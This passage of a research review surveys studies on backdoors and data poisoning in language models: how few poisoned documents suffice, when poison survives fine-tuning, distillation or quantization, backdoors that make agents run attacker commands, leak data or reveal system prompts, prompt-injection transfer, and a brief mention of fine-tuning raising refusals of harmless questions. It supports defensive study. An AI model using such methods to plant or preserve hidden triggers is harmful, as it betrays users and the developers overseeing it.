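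The study covers only 32 texts of each kind and relies on simulated updates at the saved checkpoints. It also selected only memorised texts that the finished model could still reproduce, which excludes any the model learned early and then forgot. The study can therefore show why some early learning survives, but not how much. If the explanation also holds for backdoors, an early one could last a long time, since ordinary text almost never contains the trigger and training on it may do little to remove the response.

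### A fixed number of poisoned documents

The most extensive evidence on backdoors in pretraining comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. For each size they used about 20 tokens of training data per weight, a common rule of thumb, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and twice as much data. Each dataset had 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered through it at random, and they trained three models for each combination.

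The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the *perplexity*, or unpredictability, of the model's output. An increase of more than 50 corresponded to noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase passed 200 by the end of training at every model size.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for a 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. The backdoor also appeared at similar points in training across the sizes, especially with 500 documents. Halfway through training, a large model and a small one had been trained on about the same number of poisoned documents but very different amounts of clean text.

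This seems to conflict with another result from Wei and colleagues, who found that models memorised the same inserted texts less well in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion. The results may differ because the models had to learn different things. To recite a passage, a model must predict a long run of ordinary words in one exact order, while other text constantly trains it to predict different words. A backdoor of this kind needs only a crude response to a phrase that doesn't appear in clean text.

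General damage from bad data depends on the share of the training data that is bad. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly Cε^a, where C and a changed with model size and as training went on. The fixed-number result for backdoors therefore should not be extended to every kind of flaw.

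### Early and late poison in pretraining

Comparing the 72 models can't separate the effects of early and late poison, because the poisoned documents were spread throughout each run. To test timing, Souly and colleagues took checkpoints of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights from 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches into a run of 143,000, or about 24%, 50% and 99% of the way through. They trained each checkpoint on ten batches of entirely poisoned text, which taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. They used the same low learning rate each time, so that only the amount of earlier training differed.

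All three checkpoints learned the backdoor equally fast, reaching a high attack success rate after four batches. When the researchers repeated the test with each checkpoint's original learning rate, it took about the same number of batches, though the results from the earliest checkpoint were noisier.

A model near the end of pretraining is therefore about as easy to poison as one a quarter of the way through, at least with this much poison. Four batches contain about 4,000 sequences of text, and that much poison could hide small differences between the checkpoints. The test also leaves out the first quarter of training, which includes the period when models may learn most readily. And it measures how quickly a model learns a backdoor, not how long the backdoor lasts.

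To test how long the backdoor lasts, Souly and colleagues trained the latest checkpoint on five poisoned batches and then finished the run on clean data, a little under 1,000 batches. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean batches, which means it would drop about as much between 10 and 100 batches as between 100 and 1,000. A short round of fine-tuning designed to correct the behaviour reduced the rate much faster, bringing it close to zero.

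Poison that enters at batch 35,000 has about 108,000 clean batches after it, poison at 71,000 has about 72,000, and poison at 142,000 has about 1,000. The early poison therefore gets only 1.5 times as much clean training as the middle poison, which gets 72 times as much as the late poison. If the logarithmic decline in success held over the whole run, the difference in success between middle and late poison would be about ten times the difference between early and middle. A flaw from the end of the run would succeed noticeably more often than an older one, but it would hardly matter whether the older one came from the first quarter or the second. This extrapolates from about 1,000 batches at the lowest learning rate, and the larger updates earlier in a run would probably erase a backdoor faster.

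How long a backdoor lasts also depends on the mixture of poisoned and clean data used to plant it. Starting from the halfway checkpoint, Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor with three mixtures until its success rate was close to 100%, then trained each resulting model on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The three backdoors faded at different speeds. One faded faster than another at first but had the higher success rate of the two after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's success rate just after planting is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will last. Because the researchers tested only three mixtures, they draw no conclusion about what makes a backdoor durable.

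Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, the models sometimes switched to German in response to phrases that only resembled the trigger. Further clean training soon removed most of these false activations, while the real trigger often still worked. A backdoor planted somewhat before the end of a run may therefore be weaker at release but harder for a tester to find by accident.

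### Path dependence in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues found that the order of the data had a stronger effect in fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. As long as they mixed the poisoned examples evenly through the data, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they increased the total from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

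They then put all the poison at the start or at the end, with a constant learning rate. Twenty poisoned samples were enough to implant the backdoor at the start but not at the end. This is surprising, because only the backdoor learned at the start had to survive later clean training. The clean examples must have made the backdoor harder to learn without completely removing one that was already there. In line with this, the model needed fewer poisoned samples at the end if it had first trained on 1,000 examples rather than 10,000.

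This is *path dependence*, meaning that the finished model depends on the order of its training data as well as the contents. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for it, but they suspect that clean fine-tuning moves the weights to a point from which the backdoor is harder to reach.

Early poisoning had an advantage only at small doses. With 100 or more poisoned samples, poison at the end of training worked very well, and the researchers describe poison at the start as mostly ineffective over the range they tested. When they continued training on about 100,000 clean examples after early poisoning, the success rate fell to nearly zero, regardless of the number of poisoned samples.

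These results are consistent because learning a backdoor is different from retaining it. More clean pretraining didn't make a backdoor harder for the Pythia checkpoints to learn from thousands of poisoned sequences, but clean fine-tuning did make one harder for the Llama model to learn from twenty samples. The tests differed in the dose and in the kind of clean data. The Pythia checkpoints had seen different amounts of the same broad mixture of text, whereas the Llama model was adapting to a new and narrower set of examples. The fall to nearly zero concerns retention. It followed a long stretch of clean fine-tuning at a constant learning rate, while the slow decline in Pythia occurred over a short stretch at a very low learning rate. A backdoor can therefore be easiest to plant at the start of a run and still be unlikely to remain at the end.

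Souly and colleagues repeated the Llama experiments with a learning rate that fell linearly from the same starting value. Evenly mixed poison worked about as well as before and was now the most effective. Poison at the end had been very effective at the constant rate, but now it mostly failed because the updates had become too small for the model to learn much from it. Poison at the start still mostly failed.

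The learning rate alone can have a strong effect. In tests on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned samples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. A late point in a run therefore favours a flaw only if the learning rate is still high enough for the model to learn it.

### When the learning rate rises again

In many current training runs, developers add a stage called *mid-training* between pretraining and post-training, in which they use higher-quality data and raise the learning rate again. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this with models of 6.9 billion weights in *Alignment Pretraining*. They lowered the learning rate from a peak of 0.0003 to 0.000012 over 500 billion tokens of pretraining. For mid-training they raised it to 0.000225, almost 19 times its low point, then lowered it to zero over another 50 billion tokens.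 Data in this stage can therefore cause large updates even though little pretraining remains to undo them.

Tice and colleagues tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AI systems makes it more likely to behave badly itself. They generated documents in which an AI system chooses a harmful action, such as deceiving its developers, and varied when in training they used them. They then gave each model 2,671 scenarios like those in the documents, each with a choice between a harmful action and an acceptable one, and counted the harmful choices. Finally, they put all the models through identical post-training and repeated the test.

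| When the model saw the documents | Tokens of such documents | Harmful choices before post-training | Harmful choices after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | 45% | 35% |
| Throughout pretraining and mid-training | 5.5 billion | 51% | 27% |
| In mid-training only | 0.5 billion | 67% | 45% |
| In the final 1% only | 0.5 billion | 74% | 46% |

Before post-training, the documents had a larger effect the later they first appeared, even though the models with late exposure saw only about a tenth as many. The same order held on 1,503 scenarios with no matching documents, where the rates were 68% for the final 1%, 60% for mid-training and 40% for the other two models. Concentration may explain part of the effect of the final 1%, since these documents made up half the text in that stage and about 1% in mid-training.

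The comparison between the second and third rows is the most puzzling. Both models saw the same amount of this material in mid-training, and the only planned difference is that one had already seen ten times as much in pretraining. That model made far fewer harmful choices, and its rate fell sharply early in mid-training even though it was still being trained on these documents. It should have made more harmful choices if learning from the material early made later training on it more effective.

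Tice and colleagues could not explain the fall. To explain the low rate after post-training, they cite earlier work suggesting that bad behaviour is easier to train out of a model that has had more exposure to it. They ran each condition only once, so some of the difference may be chance.

Documents about well-behaved AI systems gave a different order. Before post-training, the rate of harmful choices was 9% with exposure throughout, 6% with exposure only in mid-training and 1% with exposure only in the final 1%. After post-training, the rates were 13%, 24% and 15%, so the model with the longest exposure went from worst to best. No model saw the documents early and then went through mid-training without them, so the experiment doesn't show how much of an early flaw would remain on its own.

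### Evidence from safety training

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, studied the timing of another beneficial trait. They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens, beginning with text that had been screened for harmful content. They added safety data after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, and one model never received any. The safety data included harmful texts rewritten to explain the danger and examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. The researchers also tagged harmful material with a special marker.

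The best starting point depended on how the researchers generated text from the finished model. With ordinary sampling, which picks each next token at random from the ten most likely, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest. The model that had seen only screened text was the least safe before post-training. The researchers also tried SafeBeam, which develops ten candidate continuations at once and discards the half that seem most likely to produce the harmful-content marker next. With SafeBeam, starting at 0% gave the best results on the standard tests.

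The pattern was similar after fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems. Starting at about 20% worked best with ordinary sampling, and starting at 0% worked best with SafeBeam. But when the researchers attacked the models with text optimised to break their safeguards, SafeBeam worked better with a start at 20% or 60%, and timing made no clear difference with ordinary sampling.

Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can learn more than shallow safety lessons. SafeBeam, however, depends on the model reliably linking the marker to harmful content, and an early start gives the model more time to learn that link. Consistent with this, the models that started earliest separated safe from harmful text most cleanly in their internal activity.

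Starting earlier also meant using more safety data in total, which makes it harder to isolate the effect of timing. But more data did not consistently produce a safer model, so quantity alone can't explain the results. A bigger limitation for the question of persistence is that the safety data, once introduced, continued until the end of pretraining, whereas a burst of poisoned data may end long before the model is released.

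The same weights can look more or less safe under different sampling methods, and the results of backdoor studies can also depend on how the model is tested. A test at the end of pretraining can miss a flaw that the model still retains. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attack success rate was low at the end of pretraining because the models had not yet learned the chat format used in the test. The backdoor became detectable only after clean post-training taught them that format.

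## Whether a flaw survives fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model starts with all of its parent's flaws and loses one only if the new training changes the weights that produce it. How often that happens varies widely between experiments.

### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Clean examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them can weaken a backdoor only as a side effect of the model learning something else.

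As with memorised text, the size of this side effect depends on how the updates align with what the model learned earlier. For one small update in the simplest form of training,

change in backdoor error ≈ −η × (g_clean · g_backdoor)

Here η is the learning rate and g_clean is the gradient of the error on the clean data. The backdoor error measures how far the model's response to the trigger falls short of the planted behaviour, and g_backdoor is its gradient. The dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. If the sum is negative, the update on clean data weakens the backdoor. If it is zero, the update leaves the backdoor unchanged, and if it is positive, the update strengthens it.

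Suppose a model had only two weights, one affecting only its response to the trigger and the other only its answers to clean examples. The gradients might then be (3, 0) for the trigger and (0, 5) for the clean examples, and the sum of their products would be 3 × 0 + 0 × 5 = 0. Clean training could continue indefinitely without affecting the backdoor. In a real model, the same weights affect many behaviors, so the sum is rarely exactly zero, and small effects can build up over thousands of updates.

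### Pretraining poison after clean post-training

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* trained models with 600 million, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of which was poison. Fine-tuning on clean data then turned each model into an *agent*, a system that acts on a user's behalf, in this case by writing commands for a computer to run. The fine-tuning used about 144,000 example responses, then 9,369 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally trial and error on 200 tasks that a program could check. The learning rate peaked at 0.00004 during training on the example responses, compared with 0.001 in pretraining.

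The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from an attacker's web address. One trigger was a rare string of punctuation marks in text that accompanied the user's request. The other was a file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which could occur in an ordinary request. The researchers collected 32 responses to each of about 1,000 triggered prompts and counted the attack as successful on a prompt if at least one response contained the malicious command. The table gives averages over three runs.

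| Trigger | Weights | After pretraining | After the example responses | After all post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% |
| File path | 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 2.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 4.0% |
| Rare string | 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 10.5% |

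The backdoor became much more visible after training on the example responses, and the later training stages changed it little. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of responses when the trigger was absent.

The share of prompts that produce the command at least once in 32 tries can be much higher than the share of individual responses that contain it. In the largest model, 50.9% of individual responses to the file path contained the command, but only 1.8% of responses to the rare string did. If every response to the rare string had the same 1.8% chance, about 44% of prompts would produce the command at least once in 32 tries (1 − 0.982^32). The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated in that minority of prompts, where about 17% of responses contained the command.

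Whether the flaw survived also depended on how the poisoned documents presented the behaviour. The figures in the table come from documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose. When the researchers used imitation chat transcripts instead, the final rates in the largest model were 3.2% for the file path and 0.0% for the rare string. They suggest that a model trained on transcripts learns a habit of responding, which clean chat training easily overwrites, whereas from prose it learns something more like a fact, which clean training doesn't correct.

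The backdoor weakened sharply with less poison but did not vanish. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the final rate was 20.0% with 0.1% poison and 1.4% with 0.0005% poison (2,500 documents). Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with only 250 documents, but they measured it during pretraining, before post-training could weaken it, and producing gibberish is simpler than writing one specific command.

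### What the new data teaches

A developer may also download a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tune it for a new purpose. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with agents that sent private information to an outside server when they encountered the backdoor's trigger.

In one test, the agents handled simulated customer-service requests. The researchers planted the backdoor using training data that was half poisoned, then fine-tuned the agents on 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 clean examples. Seventy of these came from an airline's customer service, and the rest covered general use of software tools. The attack success rate stayed above 90%. In another test, the agents browsed websites. A quarter of the original training data was poisoned, and the clean data came from the same dataset with the poisoned examples removed. The attack success rate stayed at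 100%.

A flaw that appears only in response to a trigger can survive retraining on a clean version of the original data. The clean examples lack the trigger, so they teach the model what to do when the trigger is absent, which it already did correctly.

Reinforcement learning didn't remove the flaw either. Boisvert and colleagues took a customer-service agent trained on data that was 5% poisoned and trained it further by trial and error on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it for each one it completed. After three passes through the tasks, its completion rate rose from 35% to 45%, but the attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 99.6%. The trigger never appeared in these tasks. Even if it had, an agent that leaked the data and then completed the task could still have earned the full reward.

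Fine-tuning on data that contradicts the planted behaviour, however, can greatly weaken it. To simulate safety training, Souly and colleagues took models that had the English-to-German backdoor and fine-tuned them on German questions answered in English. The examples didn't need to contain the trigger, because they taught the model not to write German at all. In GPT-3.5-turbo, 100 examples were enough to cut the attack success rate to below 30%, though not to zero. In the 6.9-billion-weight Pythia model, the rate fell almost to zero, whether or not the researchers had first trained it on 52,000 ordinary instructions.

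This result shows that correction can work when the data match the backdoor, but a developer who doesn't know what the backdoor does can't choose such data. Souly and colleagues also say they have not tested realistic post-training.

Some routine training may happen to target the behavior a flaw causes. Safety training, for example, teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which directly opposes a backdoor that makes it comply with them. It does much less to counter a backdoor that produces gibberish. This explanation fits earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues, which Souly and colleagues review, where gibberish backdoors survived post-training but those that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not.

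In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor with an unusual trigger, the length of the input, partly survived fine-tuning. Once the input was long enough, the model revealed its *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that a company gives a chatbot before a conversation starts. The researchers planted the backdoor using programming examples, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic, and the attack success rate fell to about 40%. Accuracy on the news task was 91.55%, almost the same as the 91.68% of a model fine-tuned from a clean base, so the usual performance check would not have revealed the backdoor.

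The choice of trigger may explain part of this fall, because ordinary training data often contains long inputs but almost never a secret phrase. Any news article above the length threshold would have given the model an example of the trigger followed by a normal answer. Wen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### The amount of training and the learning rate

Research on image classifiers had already shown that repeated fine-tuning can gradually remove a backdoor. In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) trained models to recognise handwritten digits or objects in small photographs. They poisoned the data once, usually 10% of it, then repeatedly updated each model on clean images. To imitate a changing world, they rotated the digits a little further at each update or shifted the colours of the photographs. They counted how many updates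 it took for a backdoor's success rate to fall below 50%.

The backdoors faded gradually while normal accuracy held steady. They faded faster when the images changed more between updates, because the models then had more to learn. Backdoors with obvious triggers lasted longer than those with subtle ones.

Li and colleagues also found that backdoors planted during initial training usually survived more updates than those planted in the first update with the same share of poisoned data. The researchers suggest that training from scratch spreads a backdoor more widely through the model, which makes it harder to remove. This supports the idea that early flaws last longer, although training from scratch differs from an update in more than timing. The experiment also followed a single line of descent, so it measured how long a flaw lasted, not how many models it reached.

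In the experiments, backdoor survival rose with the share of poisoned data at first, then fell, and reached zero at the highest shares. Li and colleagues proved that more poison should make a backdoor take longer to remove, but their proof applies when the error, plotted against the weights, forms a simple bowl with one lowest point. Real neural networks have a much more complicated error surface.

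Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 removed the backdoors within a single update, but after 15 updates accuracy had fallen from 99% to 91% on digits and from 92% to 60% on photographs. When the rate instead climbed to 0.5 and fell back to zero within each update, most backdoors still disappeared after one update, and accuracy after all 15 was 99% on digits and 91% on photographs.

These were small image models, but the amount of training also seems to matter for language models. Souly and colleagues' Llama model lost nearly all of its backdoor after about 100,000 clean examples, whereas Boisvert and colleagues trained their customer-service agents on at most 5,000. The two backdoors also differed in other ways, so we can't tell from this comparison how 20 times as much data would have affected the agents' backdoor.

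### Backdoors designed to last

An attacker who expects later fine-tuning can prepare a backdoor for it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a plain backdoor with P-Trojan, which they designed to survive further training. Both backdoors made a model refuse to answer when the trigger was present. The researchers planted them while training three small models to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then fine-tuned the models on clean reviews and afterwards on mathematics and programming problems.

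| Model | Plain backdoor at release | Plain backdoor after clean reviews | P-Trojan at release | P-Trojan after clean reviews | P-Trojan after mathematics and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 100% | 70% | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 46% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 87% | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

P-Trojan is meant to make the sum in the formula above positive, so that learning the clean task also reinforces the backdoor. Cui and colleagues measured how closely the two gradients align, where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means the same direction. The alignment was 0.20 for the plain backdoor and 0.60 for P-Trojan.

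This can't be the whole explanation. A score of 0.20 is positive, so by the simple formula the plain backdoor should have become slightly stronger, but in that comparison its success rate fell from 100% to 70%. The formula describes one small update to the weights, and gradients change during training. The researchers also measured agreement in the model's final layer of internal activity, not across all its weights.

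The success rates of 99% and 100% after the last stage also depended on the training data. During the mathematics and programming stage, Cui and colleagues mixed in clean film reviews to preserve the original skill. When they left the reviews out for the 1.5-billion-weight model, P-Trojan's success rate fell to 67%, and accuracy on reviews fell from 88% to 81%. Freezing some of the weights instead kept the success rate at 100%, but the model learned little programming. Both methods preserved the backdoor along with the old skill. People who download a model for an unrelated purpose may have no reason to use either method, so 67% may be a better estimate of the success rate in their models.

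### Model size and the type of trigger

It is unclear whether larger models keep backdoors better. In the agents that had poisoned pretraining data, the final success rate rose with every increase in size. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues in which backdoors survived safety training more often in larger models. But the plain backdoor that Cui and colleagues planted lasted best in the smallest of their three models. Those models came from two families and had triggers of 3, 10 and 15 tokens, so size may not have caused the difference.

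Model size may appear to affect whether a backdoor survives partly because it affects how well the model learns the backdoor. When Boisvert and colleagues poisoned 5% of the customer-service data, the attack succeeded 47% of the time in a model with 3 billion weights and almost 100% of the time in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion. A backdoor with a low initial success rate can't fall as far in later training, but it can also drop below a detection threshold sooner.

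It is also unclear why the file-path trigger worked far better than the rare-string trigger in the finished agents. Post-training might have erased more of the rare string's backdoor, or the model might never have learned it well. Boisvert and colleagues found evidence that random strings are harder to learn. At a 5% poisoning rate, a trigger of natural-looking text succeeded 98.2% of the time in their web agent, while a random string of about the same length succeeded only 8.4% of the time. They measured this right after planting the backdoors, so fading can't explain the gap.

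### One child's success rate and the share of children affected

A backdoor's success rate in one child can differ widely from its transmission rate, which is the number needed to calculate expected reach.

Suppose a base model has 100 fine-tuned children, and a backdoor works 40% of the time on average across them. If its success rate is 40% in every child, all 100 count as affected at a threshold of 10% and none at a threshold of 50%. If it always works in 40 children and never works in the other 60, then 40 count as affected at either threshold. Wen and colleagues measured a rate of about 40% after fine-tuning on news articles, but that rate comes from one fine-tuning task, so it can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

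Each average in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* comes from three runs, and their results can vary widely. For the models with 1.7 billion weights and the file-path trigger, the final rates were about 24%, 48% and 84%. One of the three passes a threshold of 50%, and all three pass 20%. These models are not siblings, however, because each was pretrained separately.

To estimate a transmission rate, researchers would have to fine-tune one backdoored base model in many of the ways that real developers use. None of these experiments did so on a large scale. Even 20 children would leave much uncertainty. If 16 of them kept the backdoor, the estimate would be 0.8, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.58 to 0.92. That range includes 0.88, the rate above which the earlier flaw reaches more models in the invented family with children B, C and D.

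Cui and colleagues also measure *persistence*, the success rate after fine-tuning divided by the rate at release. Another of their attacks, which edits the weights directly, had a persistence of 98% in the 1.5-billion-weight model, although it succeeded only 53% of the time at release and 52% after fine-tuning. A backdoor can therefore have high persistence even if it was never strong.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

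Most flaws in real models are probably accidents. A common one is vulnerability to a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. An attacker who has a model's weights can search for jailbreaks automatically, which is much harder when a company keeps the weights private.

But many private models are derived from public ones. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Yu and Sakuma (2025) studied an attacker who has the weights of a base model but can only send prompts to the models fine-tuned from it. Jailbreaks they developed on a base model worked best on the models fine-tuned from that base. They also found that a simple dividing line in the base model's internal activity separated the jailbreaks that transferred from those that did not. They take this as a sign that the shared weakness is already present in the base.

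This weakness resembles a germline mutation more than a typical backdoor does, because it is present from the start and is part of the general mechanisms that derived models inherit. Fine-tuning relies on those mechanisms to teach a model a new task from little data. If the weakness is part of how the base model represents language, ordinary fine-tuning may do little to change it.

Fine-tuning can also create weaknesses that the parent didn't have. As a control, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 clean examples. Its score on a set of easy science questions fell from 95% to 50%, partly because the model had stopped answering with just the letter of its choice. It also refused 29% of harmless questions that sounded dangerous, up from 6%. Earlier work they cite found that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards even when the user doesn't intend it.

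A weakness of this kind first appears in the fine-tuned model, so only models derived from that model can inherit it. But if many developers fine-tune the same base model in similar ways, their models may develop the same weakness independently.

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a mild inherited weakness severe. Boisvert and colleagues studied *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or software tool output that an agent will read. Before fine-tuning, one such attack succeeded 17% of the time against their customer-service model and 41% of the time against their web model. They then fine-tuned both models on records of another agent's work. That agent obeyed the hidden instructions in 5% of the customer-service examples and 2.3% of the web examples. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded 100% of the time against the customer-service model and about 92% of the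 time against the web model. The weakness therefore came partly from the base model and partly from the fine-tuning data.

### Flaws that a model has but does not show

A model can have a backdoor that a test doesn't detect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest model produced the malicious command for only 0.4% of prompts with the rare string after pretraining, but for 10.5% after clean post-training. The persistence measure would put this backdoor at about 2,600% of its original strength, although the clean data had taught the model the chat format of the test and nothing about the backdoor.

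Before post-training, the backdoor with the file-path trigger appeared for 1.3% of prompts in one run of the largest model and 85.0% in another. Some base models would therefore pass a test that others with the same kind of poison would clearly fail.

Whether a flaw appears can also depend on how people use the model. In another experiment, Wen and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model try to email the user's conversation to an attacker once the conversation became long enough. The model tried this in 1% of conversations under 500 tokens and 78% of those over 700 tokens, and it leaked the conversation correctly in 75% of the longer ones. A tester who had only short conversations with the model would almost certainly have missed the backdoor.

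Later training can bring back part of a backdoor that seemed to be gone. Cui and colleagues also tested a version of the plain backdoor with an improved trigger. In the 1.5-billion-weight model, training on clean film reviews cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 4%, but it rose to 17% after the mathematics and programming stage. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the weights behind a backdoor have changed beyond recovery.

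Some attackers hide a flaw in the released model. Attacks such as BadBone stay inactive until someone adapts or quantizes the model. Quantization can activate a hidden flaw because rounding turns many different sets of weights into the same one. If weights are rounded to one decimal place, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Two models that behave differently at full precision can therefore become identical after rounding, so tests of the original can't guarantee that the quantized copy will behave the same way.

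Thirteen of the 18 direct children of IBM's Granite 3.1 base were quantized copies, and the other five were fine-tuned. If a base like this had a flaw that only rounding activates, the flaw could appear in the 13 quantized copies while the base and the fine-tuned models seemed unaffected. It would look like a late error that had occurred 13 times, though it had entered the lineage only once, in the base.

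Clean data can also help to create a hidden backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned data that had little effect on small models by itself could create a backdoor when they added clean, contrasting examples. A likely reason is that the contrast teaches a model when not to show the behaviour. Wen and colleagues saw something similar when they tried to create a backdoor that a code word would trigger only in long inputs. At first, the code word often triggered it in short inputs too. Adding examples of normal answers to short inputs containing the code word largely stopped this, and the backdoor still worked when the code word appeared in a long input.

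## Distillation: passing on behaviour without copying weights

A distilled model receives none of its teacher's weights, so unlike a fine-tuned model, it starts without the flaws of the model it is made from. It acquires a flaw only if the teacher's output contains some trace of that flaw.

In *sequence distillation*, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and usually discards answers that are wrong or badly formatted. The developer then trains the student to predict each piece of the teacher's answers from the text before it. This requires only the teacher's text, so the teacher's weights need not be public.

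A developer who can also read the teacher's probabilities can use *logit distillation*, which trains the student to match them. At each position in the text, training reduces the sum

Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

The sum covers every word or word piece v that could come next. The teacher's probability for v is p(v) and the student's is q(v), and the sum is zero when the two models' probabilities are identical.

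A teacher's probabilities can reveal a flaw that is hard to see in its written answers. Suppose a flaw raises the teacher's chance of starting an answer with a refusal from 0.1% to 0.2%. In 1,000 written answers, that means about two refusals instead of one, a difference a student could hardly learn from. The probabilities show the increase on every prompt.

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes the answers itself and the teacher only scores them.

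Distillation is common practice. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* that the Chinese company DeepSeek used data from its R1 model to train smaller Qwen and Llama models. The makers of Qwen3 and of Gemma 3, an open-weight family from Google, also used distillation to improve their smaller models.

### Why rare triggers tend to get lost

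Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs in one of every ten million ordinary prompts. If a developer distils the teacher on a million such prompts, there is about a nine-in-ten chance that none contains the trigger, and the student's training data will then include no example of the planted behaviour. That chance is the same whether the backdoor entered the teacher on the first day of pretraining or the last day of post-training. A flaw that appears in one answer in a hundred would leave about 10,000 examples in the same dataset.

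A single triggered example would probably not be enough either. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) distilled backdoored teachers on 3,000 prompts and varied how many contained the trigger. Their Qwen student did not learn the backdoor from 60 triggered prompts but did from 150. If one prompt in ten million contained the trigger, a dataset would need 1.5 billion prompts to contain 150 triggered ones. The experiment kept the total number of prompts fixed, so it can't show whether the threshold depends on the number of triggered prompts or their share, and the threshold could be different in a larger dataset.

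*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) tested six Llama 2 models with published backdoors, planted by other researchers, that made them comply with harmful requests. With the trigger present, these teachers complied between 10% and 93% of the time. After logit distillation on Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions that rarely contain the trigger words, no student complied more than 6% of the time. However, distillation is a poor defence against an attacker who expects it, because a backdoor that De Muri and colleagues designed to survive distillation succeeded up to about 60% of the time in students.

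### Learning from text or from probabilities

Mansurov and colleagues compared the two kinds of training directly. They planted a backdoor that made teachers refuse requests containing a trigger at least 98.5% of the time. They then distilled the teachers into students using 3,000 ordinary questions and no examples of the backdoor. Another model judged how often each student refused triggered requests. The ranges in the table cover different triggers.

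| Student | Before distillation | Trained on text | Trained on probabilities, simple triggers | Trained on probabilities, trigger designed for distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, same size as teacher | 0–1.5% | 1.5–3% | 10.5–17% | 69% |
| Qwen3, smaller than teacher | 0–1% | 0% | 6.5–11% | 19% |
| Gemma, same size as teacher | 1.5–5.5% | 1.5–2.5% | 41.5–46% | 85.5% |
| Gemma, smaller than teacher | 1.5–6% | 0–1.5% | 17–27% | 56.5% |

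Students trained on the teacher's text picked up essentially none of the backdoor, while those trained on its probabilities picked up part of it in most cases. Students of the teacher's size, which had also started from the same weights as the teacher, picked up more of it. Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

The students that inherited the backdoor refused in their own words, so a check for the exact planted sentence gave every student a success rate of zero, even the one that refused 85.5% of the time. This may explain part of the conflict with Sumit and colleagues, who counted only refusals that began with the exact planted sentence. They found that no backdoor reached a student when the prompts contained no triggers, even though their students learned partly from probabilities. But De Muri and colleagues used a judge model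 and still saw little transfer, so the type of backdoor probably matters too. Most assistant models already refuse some requests, and a student may learn to refuse more easily than it learns to comply with harmful requests.

### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data

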